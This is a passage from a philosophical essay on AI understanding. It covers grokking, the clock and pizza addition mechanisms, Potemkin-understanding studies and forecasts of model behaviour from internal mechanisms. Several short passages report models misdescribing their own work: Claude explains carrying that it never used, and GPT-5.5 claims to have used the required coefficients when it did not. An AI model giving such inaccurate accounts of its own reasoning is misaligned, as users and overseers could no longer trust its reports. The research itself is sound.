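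Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, looked for this mixture more systematically. They slightly changed a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and measured how much its average error rose. The average rises a lot when the model uses the changed weight for many kinds of input, but hardly at all when the weight matters only in a few special cases. When the researchers removed the special-case components, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

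A worse circuit can also outweigh a sound one. Some models contain a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but are still less likely to accept a valid argument that concludes that some apples are institutions than one that concludes that all apples are fruits. This happens because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are and outweigh the logical one.

People make this mistake too, and often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut and override it, and that they look for a few principles to cover many cases. People do this at their best, but Benny did neither. Beckmann and Queloz also go too far when they conclude that even broad success cannot show whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shortcuts. The bias against institutional apples shows up in the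 model's answers, so a tester could find it by varying the subject matter, without examining the model's internals.

The mixture also makes failures harder to interpret. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model may have a general method for a task and still fail because another process interferes, the question also demands an irrelevant skill, or the model has too little opportunity to work through the problem before answering. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

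### The difference in odds

A calculation shows how much these differences could matter. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that before a test, a person and a model are each as likely to understand the subject as not, so the odds are 1:1. After a pass, the odds become

odds before × (chance of passing with understanding ÷ chance of passing without it).

Suppose that a person or model that understands the subject has a 0.9 chance of passing. Few people could pass without understanding, so let the chance be 0.05 for a person who doesn't understand. A model has more ways to pass without understanding, so let the chance be 0.6 for a model that doesn't understand.

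| Case | Chance of passing with understanding | Chance of passing without it | Odds of understanding after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18:1 |
| Model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5:1 |
| Model, on a test where memory and shortcuts help less | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9:1 |

After both pass the same test, we are about 95% confident that the person understands the subject and 60% confident that the model does, although we used the same rule for both. Suppose researchers then find a structure inside the model that is eight times as likely to be there if the model understands the subject as if it doesn't. That multiplies the odds by eight, from 1.5:1 to 12:1, and raises our confidence to about 92%.

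The multiplication is legitimate only if, among systems that passed the test, the finding is eight times more likely in those that understand than in those that don't. If researchers searched for the parts that produced the correct answers on the test, they would find some in every model that passed, and the finding would add no evidence. A structure that handles cases the test never covered would be more informative.

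Asking more questions could provide as much evidence as inspecting the mechanism. Six independent tests as weak as the first would raise the odds from 1:1 to about 11:1, and a seventh would raise them to 17:1. But a model that has memorised the answers to one past exam paper has probably memorised the answers to others, so passing a second test is weaker evidence than passing the first. One test with unfamiliar questions may provide more evidence than six ordinary ones, as the last row of the table suggests.

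With the same numbers, failure is also weaker evidence in the model. The odds against understanding are about 9.5:1 for a person who fails, but only 4:1 for a model that fails. These odds don't depend on any particular view of what understanding is. Someone who thinks it is just a general ability can replace "understands" with "will cope with new cases" and do the same calculation.

### Models that define a concept and misapply it

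The figure of 0.6 is invented, but Mancoridis and colleagues provide some evidence that the true figure can be high for some tests. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the models misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would give 50%. (The published rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it to make guessing equal 1.) The models also failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

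These results suggest that a correct definition is very weak evidence that one of these models understands the concept. If, again for illustration, the models understood half of the concepts and defined all of those correctly, they must also have correctly defined at least 88% of the rest to reach 94.2% overall. A correct definition would then raise the odds that a model understands a concept from even to at most 1.13:1.

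The researchers also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before it was tested on ten more. This improved the later results only modestly. In another experiment, models produced examples of a concept and then judged in a separate query whether the examples fitted it. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, while those of o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, were inconsistent only about 1.5% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models had to write, answer and grade their own questions on a topic.

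Mancoridis and colleagues say that such combinations of right and wrong answers are irreconcilable with any answer a human would give. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. This is a serious gap, because the argument is about a difference between people and models, but the study measured only models. The post's guess is that people would make fewer mistakes than the models, which seems likely for rhyme schemes and less obvious for game theory.

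### Whether newer models still do this

The models in that study are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Related tests suggest that the problem has shrunk in strong models but not disappeared.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere and had them write code to calculate the answers. GPT-5.5 with reasoning mode on got 97.6% right. To check for memorised answers, the researchers changed the numbers in most of the problems, and accuracy stayed almost the same. Memorised answers would have been wrong for the new numbers, so the researchers got good evidence against pure recall without inspecting any circuits.

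The researchers also changed one condition in a problem so that the usual method no longer applied, and counted how often a model failed the altered version after solving the original. The rate ranged from 3% to 36% across nine model set-ups. Many of the wrong answers were exactly the numbers the researchers had predicted a model would give if it kept using the old method, so these answers revealed which method the models had used. In one case, seven of the nine set-ups gave the predicted wrong answer.

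Nearly all the models failed a problem that asked about pollution spreading on a completely overcast night and specified which set of coefficients to use. GPT-5.5 used a different, well-known set but stated that it had used the required one. Another model wrongly reasoned that night air must be stable, when thick cloud prevents this. Ran and colleagues offer this problem only as an illustration, but it is close to what the Potemkin study found, since the models gave plausible descriptions of incorrect work. Test format also affected scores on a different set of problems, where models did 12 to 27 percentage points better when choosing from four options than when calculating the answer, even after the researchers corrected for lucky guesses and faulty answer keys.

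Unfamiliar physics is harder still. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to work out the laws, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. They passed six of fifteen runs in a world where force is proportional to velocity rather than acceleration, six of fifteen under Aristotle's physics, and none of fifteen in a more complicated invented world. There, they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would go up or down, but often got the amount wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. This is a small study by one researcher, and newer models have replaced all three. Still, these errors are what one would expect if familiar methods compete with newly learned ones inside a model.

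A little help can sometimes narrow the gap between knowing a rule and using it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated what a character in a story was aware of in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted what the character would do in only 28.9%, which is worse than guessing between the two options. A reminder about the character's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2%. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones, but it supports Millière and Rathkopf's warning that a failed test may understate what a model can do.

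### A result that nobody had found before

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In May 2026, as Zhang mentions, OpenAI reported that one of its models had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points a unit distance apart, and nine outside mathematicians helped verify it. A system that only repeated what people had written would more likely have repeated the conjecture than refuted it.

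The model cannot have retrieved the counterexample from its training text, because nobody had found one. The mimicry argument is also much weaker here, because a counterexample has to refute the conjecture, not just sound like something a mathematician might write. So novelty removes the main reasons for setting the chance of passing without understanding as high as 0.6. If that chance falls to 0.1, one pass raises the odds to 9:1, close to the 12:1 that previously required both a pass and an inspection.

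Almost everyone who understands geometry would fail to solve a problem that had stood since 1946, so the probability of success with understanding is also low. But how much success changes the odds that a system understands depends on the ratio of that probability to the probability of success without understanding. If one in a thousand systems that understood the subject would succeed, and one in a hundred thousand of those that didn't, success would multiply the odds by 100.

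Zhang points out that in work of this kind people supply the exact problem and the test of success, which leaves open whether the model could have found the question for itself. A system that can check its own attempts may also succeed after many failures. Random attempts would not be enough, since the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length, so something has to steer the search towards promising steps. This may be a grasp of the subject or a large stock of useful habits, and it isn't obvious that human mathematicians rely only on the first.

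The larger doubt is how far the conclusion extends. If a person had refuted Erdős's conjecture, we would be sure that they could pass a first-year mathematics exam and fairly sure that they could follow an explicit instruction about which coefficients to use. We would be relying on our knowledge of which abilities tend to occur together in people. A model's success with a geometry problem is much weaker evidence about its understanding of air pollution or a friend's grief. It also does not show how the model answers ordinary questions. A chatbot could have memorised its answer to a question about a common illness, and that answer may work well unless the patient is an unusual case.

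## Experiments on networks that give the same answers by different mechanisms

Small neural networks allow a much more direct test of multiple realization than animals do. Researchers can train hundreds of networks on the same task, record everything that happens inside them, and change any part to see what difference it makes. They have most closely studied modular addition, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed limit, as the hours do on a 24-hour clock. If the limit is 113, then 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

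### How a small network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to add modulo 113 (sums wrap back to 0 at 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 56 comes after 55. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as the pupil who memorised the addition table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

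For most of its training, then, the network gave the same correct answers to about 3,800 training pairs, but it produced them differently at the end than at the beginning. According to Nanda and colleagues, it had learned to add by rotating around a circle. With 113 equally spaced points on the circle, each step is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°. The method works as follows for 55 + 71:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°.
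2. Add the angles. The total is 401.4°, which is one full turn and another 41.4°.
3. Compare the result with the angle of every possible answer. The number 13 is at 41.4°, so it matches.

The network does this with coordinates. If *w* = 2π/113, it represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and combines two numbers using the standard identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

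sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer.

One circle separates the answers poorly, because 14 is only 3.19° from 13 and scores 0.998. So the network uses several circles at once. On circle *k*, each number is *k* steps from the one before, which changes which numbers are neighbours. The network that the researchers examined most closely used circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle 14, the number 21 is right next to 13 and scores almost as well, but it does much worse on some of the others:

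| Circle | Score for 13 | Score for 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

(The totals give each circle equal weight, which is only roughly true of the real network.)

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles from the network's computation, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything at the other frequencies, performance improved slightly. They also found that the rotation method had formed gradually, before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf use the period just before the jump as an example of interference, since the network already contained a general method but its memorised answers still got in the way.

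### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative to the rotation method. The researchers trained similar networks on addition with a limit of 59. Some were standard transformers, whose attention mechanism adjusts how much each part of the input contributes. In others, the researchers fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. Networks of both types could learn to answer every pair correctly, and in both the numbers often formed circles. But Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network they examined used the rotation method, which they named the clock, and that the one with fixed attention used a different method, which they named the pizza.

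The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Modulo 113, 55 and 71 add up to 13, and their midpoint lies in the direction 200.7°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 13, lies in the opposite direction, at 20.7°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. Doubling either direction gives the angle of 13, since 401.4° and 41.4° are the same angle.

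The two methods score a possible answer *c* slightly differently:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 55 + 71 it is 0.90. The pair 35 and 91 also gives 13, but these numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so the factor is only 0.01 and the midpoint provides little information about the sum. A clock would give 13 a score of 1 in both cases. A pizza network compensates by using other circles, such as circle 14, where the factor for 35 and 91 is 0.98.

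Which method a network learns seems to depend on what its parts can do easily. The clock method must multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible, while the pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which the network's other layers can readily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between fixed and normal, the networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which the researchers left unexplained.

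Since the answers were identical, the researchers needed other ways to tell the methods apart. They compared how slightly changing each number's internal representation would affect the network's scores. The pizza method adds the two representations, so changing either should have the same effect, whereas the clock method multiplies them, so the effects should usually differ. On a scale where 100% is a complete match, the result was 99.4% for the pizza network and 33.4% for the clock network. The researchers also measured how much the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower values mean greater dependence. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. When they reduced each network to its three main circles, the clock network still got every pair right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to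 91.4%.

The distance measure uses only the network's output scores, so someone could have detected the difference without examining the network's internals. Bechtel and Mundale would have expected a finer description of the two abilities to reveal such a difference. The two networks have the same ability if that means giving right answers, but not if it includes how much higher they score the right answer than the others.

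### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute even the claim that these networks use two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one more abstract method, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

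This method gives an exact answer because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1. A prime limit such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each circle gives high scores to a set of numbers that are close together on it, and the network picks the number that scores high on all the circles. For 55 + 71, circle 14 gives high scores to 13 and its neighbours on the circle, 5 and 21, but the other circles rule out 5 and 21. The clock and the pizza both do this, although they calculate the scores differently.

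The researchers tested the idea on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They could usually replace the activity of individual neurons with simple waves, or sums of waves, without making the network less accurate. As their theory predicted, the number of circles needed grew only with the logarithm of the limit. When the limit was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use circles that divide the numbers into exact groups, as the original theorem does. A later paper on modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), credits this work with unifying all the known algorithms for modular addition.

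*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, covers whole groups of neurons in hundreds of networks, as well as in downloaded copies of the original clock and pizza networks. In both of the original networks, the neurons belonging to one circle had a flat, disc-shaped pattern of activity, as the pizza method predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". In a network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations, the pattern was shaped like the surface of a doughnut, though they point out that flattening this surface in the right way produces the disc.

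Some other researchers have not adopted this conclusion. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), for example, still describes the network from 2023 as using the clock. The original clock and pizza networks scored very differently on the tests that Zhong and colleagues devised, so some difference between them remains to be explained, but it may not be a difference in algorithm.

### What grain does to the charge of chauvinism

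At a fine grain there are two mechanisms here, or at least Zhong and colleagues thought so, and at a coarser grain there is one. Whether a mechanism-based criterion is chauvinistic therefore depends on the grain at which someone states it. Suppose that the criterion is modelled on the network that Nanda and colleagues described, and take their description of it as correct:

| What the criterion requires | What would meet it |
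|---|---|
| The same five circles | That network and perhaps a few others |
| The clock formula | Clock networks, but no pizza networks |
| Several approximate groups that together single out the answer | Clock and pizza networks, but hardly any people |
| Any general procedure that gives the right answer for new pairs | Clock networks, pizza networks and people who can do the sum |

Most people would find 55 + 71 modulo 113 by adding in columns to get 126 and then subtracting 113. Under a criterion that required the approximate groups, all these networks would understand modular addition, but almost no people would. Even a description broad enough to cover all the networks is therefore too narrow to be a criterion of understanding.

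Comparing the networks with people also gives a better example of multiple realization than comparing the clock with the pizza. Polger and Shapiro require two realizations to differ by more than ordinary variation within a kind. The clock and the pizza may fail that test, because some networks mix the two and both may really be pizzas. But people add in columns and then subtract, which has very little in common with rotating around five circles. One narrow ability therefore has two mechanisms with different algorithms, which the cases of EG and the crows could not show.

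A defender of the generic reading can accept all this and use the broadest description in the table, though that may only be a claim about ability. A complete table of sums is a useful test case. Block's lookup-table machine was too large for the universe, but modular addition with a modulus of 113 needs only 12,769 entries, which would fit in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet would answer every question that the network can answer, and there would be no new pairs to reveal that it was only looking up answers. It could not handle a modulus of 114, but neither could the network, which has no symbol for the extra number and whose circles were fixed at 113 points by training.

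On the evidential reading, knowing the mechanism doesn't help predict anything more about such pairs, so it gives no reason to rank the network above the spreadsheet. Those who think the network has at least a small grasp of addition and the spreadsheet has none must therefore appeal to something internal. Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which is later than the paper with three tiers, offers a way to say what this is. It defines a model's understanding in terms of "sound circuitry", meaning roughly that the model's internal states correspond to the structure of the subject and that its steps use this correspondence to get answers right. Different mechanisms can be sound, and the same model may use different ones on different occasions.

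Rotation fits this definition well. If one of the numbers goes up by one, its angle and the answer's angle both move by the same amount, wherever they started. The entries in the spreadsheet are as unconnected as Aunt Bertha's stored replies. This difference doesn't depend on whether the method is human, since column addition also relates one sum to the next. The requirement is coarse, but it concerns more than the answers. The earlier paper left open whether the mechanism is part of what understanding is, and this one makes it part.

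### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Language models can add numbers, although they are not trained only on addition. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completed the sum 36 + 59. As Queloz and Beckmann explain, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computations using parts that are easier to interpret, then calculated how much each part contributes to the activity of later ones. The result is an approximate diagram of the routes from the question to the answer, and it leaves some of the computation unexplained.

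One route used stored associations between sums and their answers to reach the estimate of about 92, while a parallel route used only the last digits to determine that the answer ended in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one closest to 92 is 95. The estimate was off by three, but any estimate off by less than five is close enough to identify the exact answer once the last digit is known.

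The last-digit route performs addition modulo 10. Neither route could do the sum alone, so the whole method finds the number that fits two incomplete descriptions, which also makes it similar to the method that McCracken and colleagues describe.

When asked how it got 95, however, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but the researchers found that Claude had used a different one. Queloz and Beckmann say that the model can both perform the calculation and explain how to do one, but that the two abilities are not integrated. When people explain a task, the principles they cite normally guide how they do it.

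The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which are full of carrying, but learned to calculate by having to predict the right number. Nothing in that training required its explanations to match its calculations. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another arithmetic problem in which Claude settled on the final number first, then produced steps that led to it.

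The example concerns only an answer given at once, without written working. A model that writes out each digit and the carry can use what it has written, so the schoolbook method may then be much of how it gets the answer. Newer models may also add differently. The mismatch alone doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition, because people can often explain only vaguely how they do things, such as recognising a friend's face. Unlike Claude, though, they don't usually describe a detailed procedure they never used.

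### A lesser grasp of addition or a different one

Someone who thinks Claude has a lesser grasp of addition can start from why carrying works. The schoolbook method treats 36 as three tens and six ones, and carrying is correct because ten ones make a ten. A pupil who understands this can see that the same steps work for numbers of any length, and can adapt them to hours and minutes, where she carries at sixty. The stored associations that put 36 + 59 near 92 contain no such reason, and may be reliable for two-digit numbers only because the training text includes so many of them. On this view, Claude's method is closer to what Skemp called "rules without reasons".

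The separation between Claude's explanation and its calculation strengthens this argument. When a pupil discovers that she has been carrying wrongly, she corrects one rule, and all her later sums change. But correcting Claude's explanation of carrying might leave the routes that produce 95 unchanged. If understanding is a grasp of connections, a system lacks an important one when the reasons for a method have no influence on how the system uses it.

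One reason to think the network's grasp of addition is merely different is that the schoolbook method also depends on memory. A pupil who adds in columns remembers that 6 + 9 = 15 rather than working it out, and we still say she understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann warn against the "heuristic exclusion fallacy", which is to conclude that a performance shows no understanding because one part of it is a crude shortcut. A rough estimate alone is a poor way to add, but combined with the last digit it gives an exact answer. People use similar tricks, and many of us would add 36 and 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, without carrying anything.

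An unfamiliar method can reflect the subject better than the usual one. In addition modulo 113, numbers return to 0 when they reach 113, and on a circle this happens automatically after a full turn. Teachers use clock faces to explain modular arithmetic for the same reason. Someone who adds in columns has to subtract 113 as a separate step. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to rate the network lower only because hardly anyone calculates with cosines.

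*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) adds to the case for a different grasp. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers had thought it might simply move six places around a circle, because it represents the months in one. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. These neurons also use circles, but ones suited to decimal numbers, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The circle that repeats every 5 can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but the others together can.

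Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by moving parts of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they transferred the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred the state for six months after August into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. One would hope to find a single procedure for sums, calendars and clocks in something that had grasped what these problems have in common, and the pupil who memorised the table has no such procedure.

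The same study found that for intervals of up to one full cycle, the model was right about hours 97% of the time, weekdays 92% and months 82%. Most of its mistakes came when it had to go past the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. On longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, it often had the correct sum of 30 internally but gave the wrong month. It also couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its mechanism is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that mechanism is used correctly and determines the output. In these terms, Llama's understanding of addition is fairly deep but has a weak hold on its calendar answers.

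This verdict also depends on how finely the mechanism is described. Queloz and Beckmann also cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in Llama-3 as a collection of heuristics, each of which applies only to certain ranges of numbers. This description may be compatible with a general adding mechanism, though it sounds much less impressive. Each neuron can handle a limited set of cases while a group of neurons covers them all. Someone who looked only at single neurons might conclude that the model had no general method, just as someone who looked only at the estimate of 92 might conclude that Claude couldn't add.

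The case that Claude has a different grasp of addition seems stronger as far as calculation is concerned. Unfamiliar steps, stored facts and rough estimates don't make a method inferior if together they handle the full range of sums. Experiments can test how far Claude's method extends, which can't be inferred from its being non-human. The separation between calculating and explaining is a better reason to call Claude's grasp incomplete. This reason isn't chauvinistic, because it would also apply to a person who added perfectly in columns but gave an explanation unrelated to how she did it, and it wouldn't apply to a model that added by combining an estimate with the last digit and could explain why that works.

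## Experiments on whether internal mechanisms predict performance on new cases

On the evidential reading, it doesn't matter whether a model adds in a lesser way than people do or only in a different way. What matters is how many sums the method will get right. This gives defenders of mechanism-based criteria their main reply to the charge of chauvinism, which makes three claims:

1. To understand a subject is to have a general and robust ability to deal with it, whatever mechanism produces that ability.
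2. Nobody can test such an ability on every case.
3. What happens inside a system on the cases people have tested is evidence of how it will do on the rest.

Under the first claim, Martians, crows and neural networks can understand things in their own ways, and teachers can keep judging pupils by their answers. Experiments could refute only the third claim. If it is true, someone who knows a system's mechanism should predict its success on new inputs better than someone who knows only its past scores or its confidence in its answers. Otherwise, a defender of this reply has no reason to examine the mechanism.

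### Forecasting which answers will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this claim directly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, five tasks: picking out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. For each task, the researchers started with at least a partial account of the model's mechanism on familiar inputs. They changed the inputs in two ways that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by adding typos or switching to another currency. The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points, and the researchers tried to forecast which answers would be wrong.

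In the price task, the model answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7.50." Earlier researchers had proposed that models do this with two checks, one against the lower limit and one against the upper limit. Huang and colleagues located each check in the model's internal state and used a method they call counterfactual simulation. With invented prices, it works like this:

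1. Take a familiar question that the model answers correctly, such as whether an item at $3 costs between $5 and $10. The item fails the lower check and passes the upper one, so the answer is no.
2. Give the model a new question, such as whether an item at £7.50 costs between £5 and £10. Record the part of its internal state that carries the lower check, which the item should pass.
3. Run the $3 question again, but replace the part that carries the lower check with the recorded one. Leave everything else alone.
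4. See whether the answer changes from no to yes. It should, if the model carried out the lower check properly on the new question.
5. Repeat this with other familiar questions, and test the upper check in the same way. The more often the answers come out as the mechanism implies, the more likely it is that the model got the new question right.

This method compares the model with its own earlier way of working, not with a human's. The model seems to skip the upper check when an item is too cheap, and the researchers took that into account. They have to think of a possible mechanism before they can look for it, so human ideas affect what they find, but they also check each idea against the model's internals. The method could still be unfair to a model that used one sound procedure for dollars and another for pounds, because the model would fail the method's check even though it got the answer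 right. The forecasts were good enough to suggest that this seldom happened.

Huang and colleagues scored each forecasting method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On price questions in a new currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, while the best forecast based on the probability the model assigned to its own words scored 0.631. Across all the tasks, counterfactual simulation improved the average score on changed inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods, and it was the best method for eight of the ten changes.

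Access to the model's internals was not enough by itself to predict performance on new cases. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell right answers from wrong ones. When it read the state at the end of the question, it scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but only 0.627 on those in the new currency. The internal pattern it had learned was a much less reliable sign of a right answer in the new currency.

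In one version of the city task, the prompt included two worked examples from a single country. The model was right about 90% of the time under the usual conditions, and less often when the examples came from certain countries:

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Forecast from confidence | Forecast from mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
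| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The evidential reply predicts this pattern. Knowing the mechanism added nothing while the model was performing about as well as usual, but it added a great deal once the model's accuracy dropped.

The advantage was smaller for exam questions, at 0.81 against 0.77 when the researchers added a misleading option. They knew how the model selects an option, but not how it works out the law or algebra. Confidence was the better predictor when the Harry Potter passages were longer than usual. The rival methods did not include further questioning. A tester could ask each question in several wordings and trust only the answers that stayed the same, but the study did not test whether that would have worked as well.

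### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to say whether a string of brackets was valid. They deliberately chose training strings that fitted two rules equally well, so that a model's past performance could not predict which rule it would follow on new strings. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up in the right order. The string `(())` passes both rules, while `)(` passes only the counting rule, so the researchers kept strings like `)(` out of training.

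All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like )( some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These few cannot have used that rule on the familiar strings, because they would have got half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that these networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on.

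The researchers examined each network's attention on familiar strings to forecast which rule it would follow. In some networks, one component distinguished places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other places. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Attention patterns improved the forecast even when the researchers already knew the network's depth and other training settings.

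The same approach worked for 79 networks that turned statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The training sentences didn't show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. Networks with a component that attended strongly to the main-clause verb usually moved the main-clause auxiliary, correctly, in new sentences.

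Li and colleagues then disabled the selective attention. This made some of the bracket networks follow the nesting rule less often, but it made others, which had a slightly different type of component, follow the rule more often. The second type of component was a good sign that a network had learned the rule, even though it interfered with applying it. In the networks that formed questions, disabling the selective attention made almost no difference.

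A structure can be good evidence of an ability without being part of what produces it. This fits the evidential reading well, and it is a reason not to conclude that understanding consists in a structure just because the structure accompanies it. Li and colleagues' result need not conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the most reliable signs were the ones the model actually used. Huang and colleagues were forecasting individual answers from one model, whereas Li and colleagues were comparing many models, and a side effect of learning a rule can show which networks have learned it without showing when they will apply it.

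Li and colleagues learned that an attention pattern went with the nesting rule only by testing hundreds of networks on the new strings, and nobody can train hundreds of frontier models to find similar signs.

### Sound circuits that don't settle the answer

A mechanism that works on one kind of input may have less influence on another. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Early parts of the network make B more likely, because B followed "all A are" in the first sentence. Other parts detect that B occurs in both premises and suppress it, which leaves C as the most likely answer. When the researchers removed this circuit, the model did worse, and when they kept only this circuit, it did as well as before. Both results held when they replaced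 the letters with numbers or wrote "Each A is B".

When Kim and colleagues used ordinary words and false premises, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond," the circuit was still necessary, but it alone no longer restored the model's original performance. This shows only that other parts of the model contribute to the answer in such cases. Kim and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's beliefs about the world interfere with its logic. Their better evidence for this is that changing the first term, which has no bearing on whether C or B is right, had almost no effect on the model's preference when the terms were letters, but a large effect when they were words.

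Although the model had the circuit, it did not reason soundly on every subject. The circuit also passed both tests for a form of argument that the model completed correctly only 43% of the time. The circuit is therefore stronger evidence of the model's abilities than of how the model will perform. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) confirmed that content also sways people's judgments of syllogisms.

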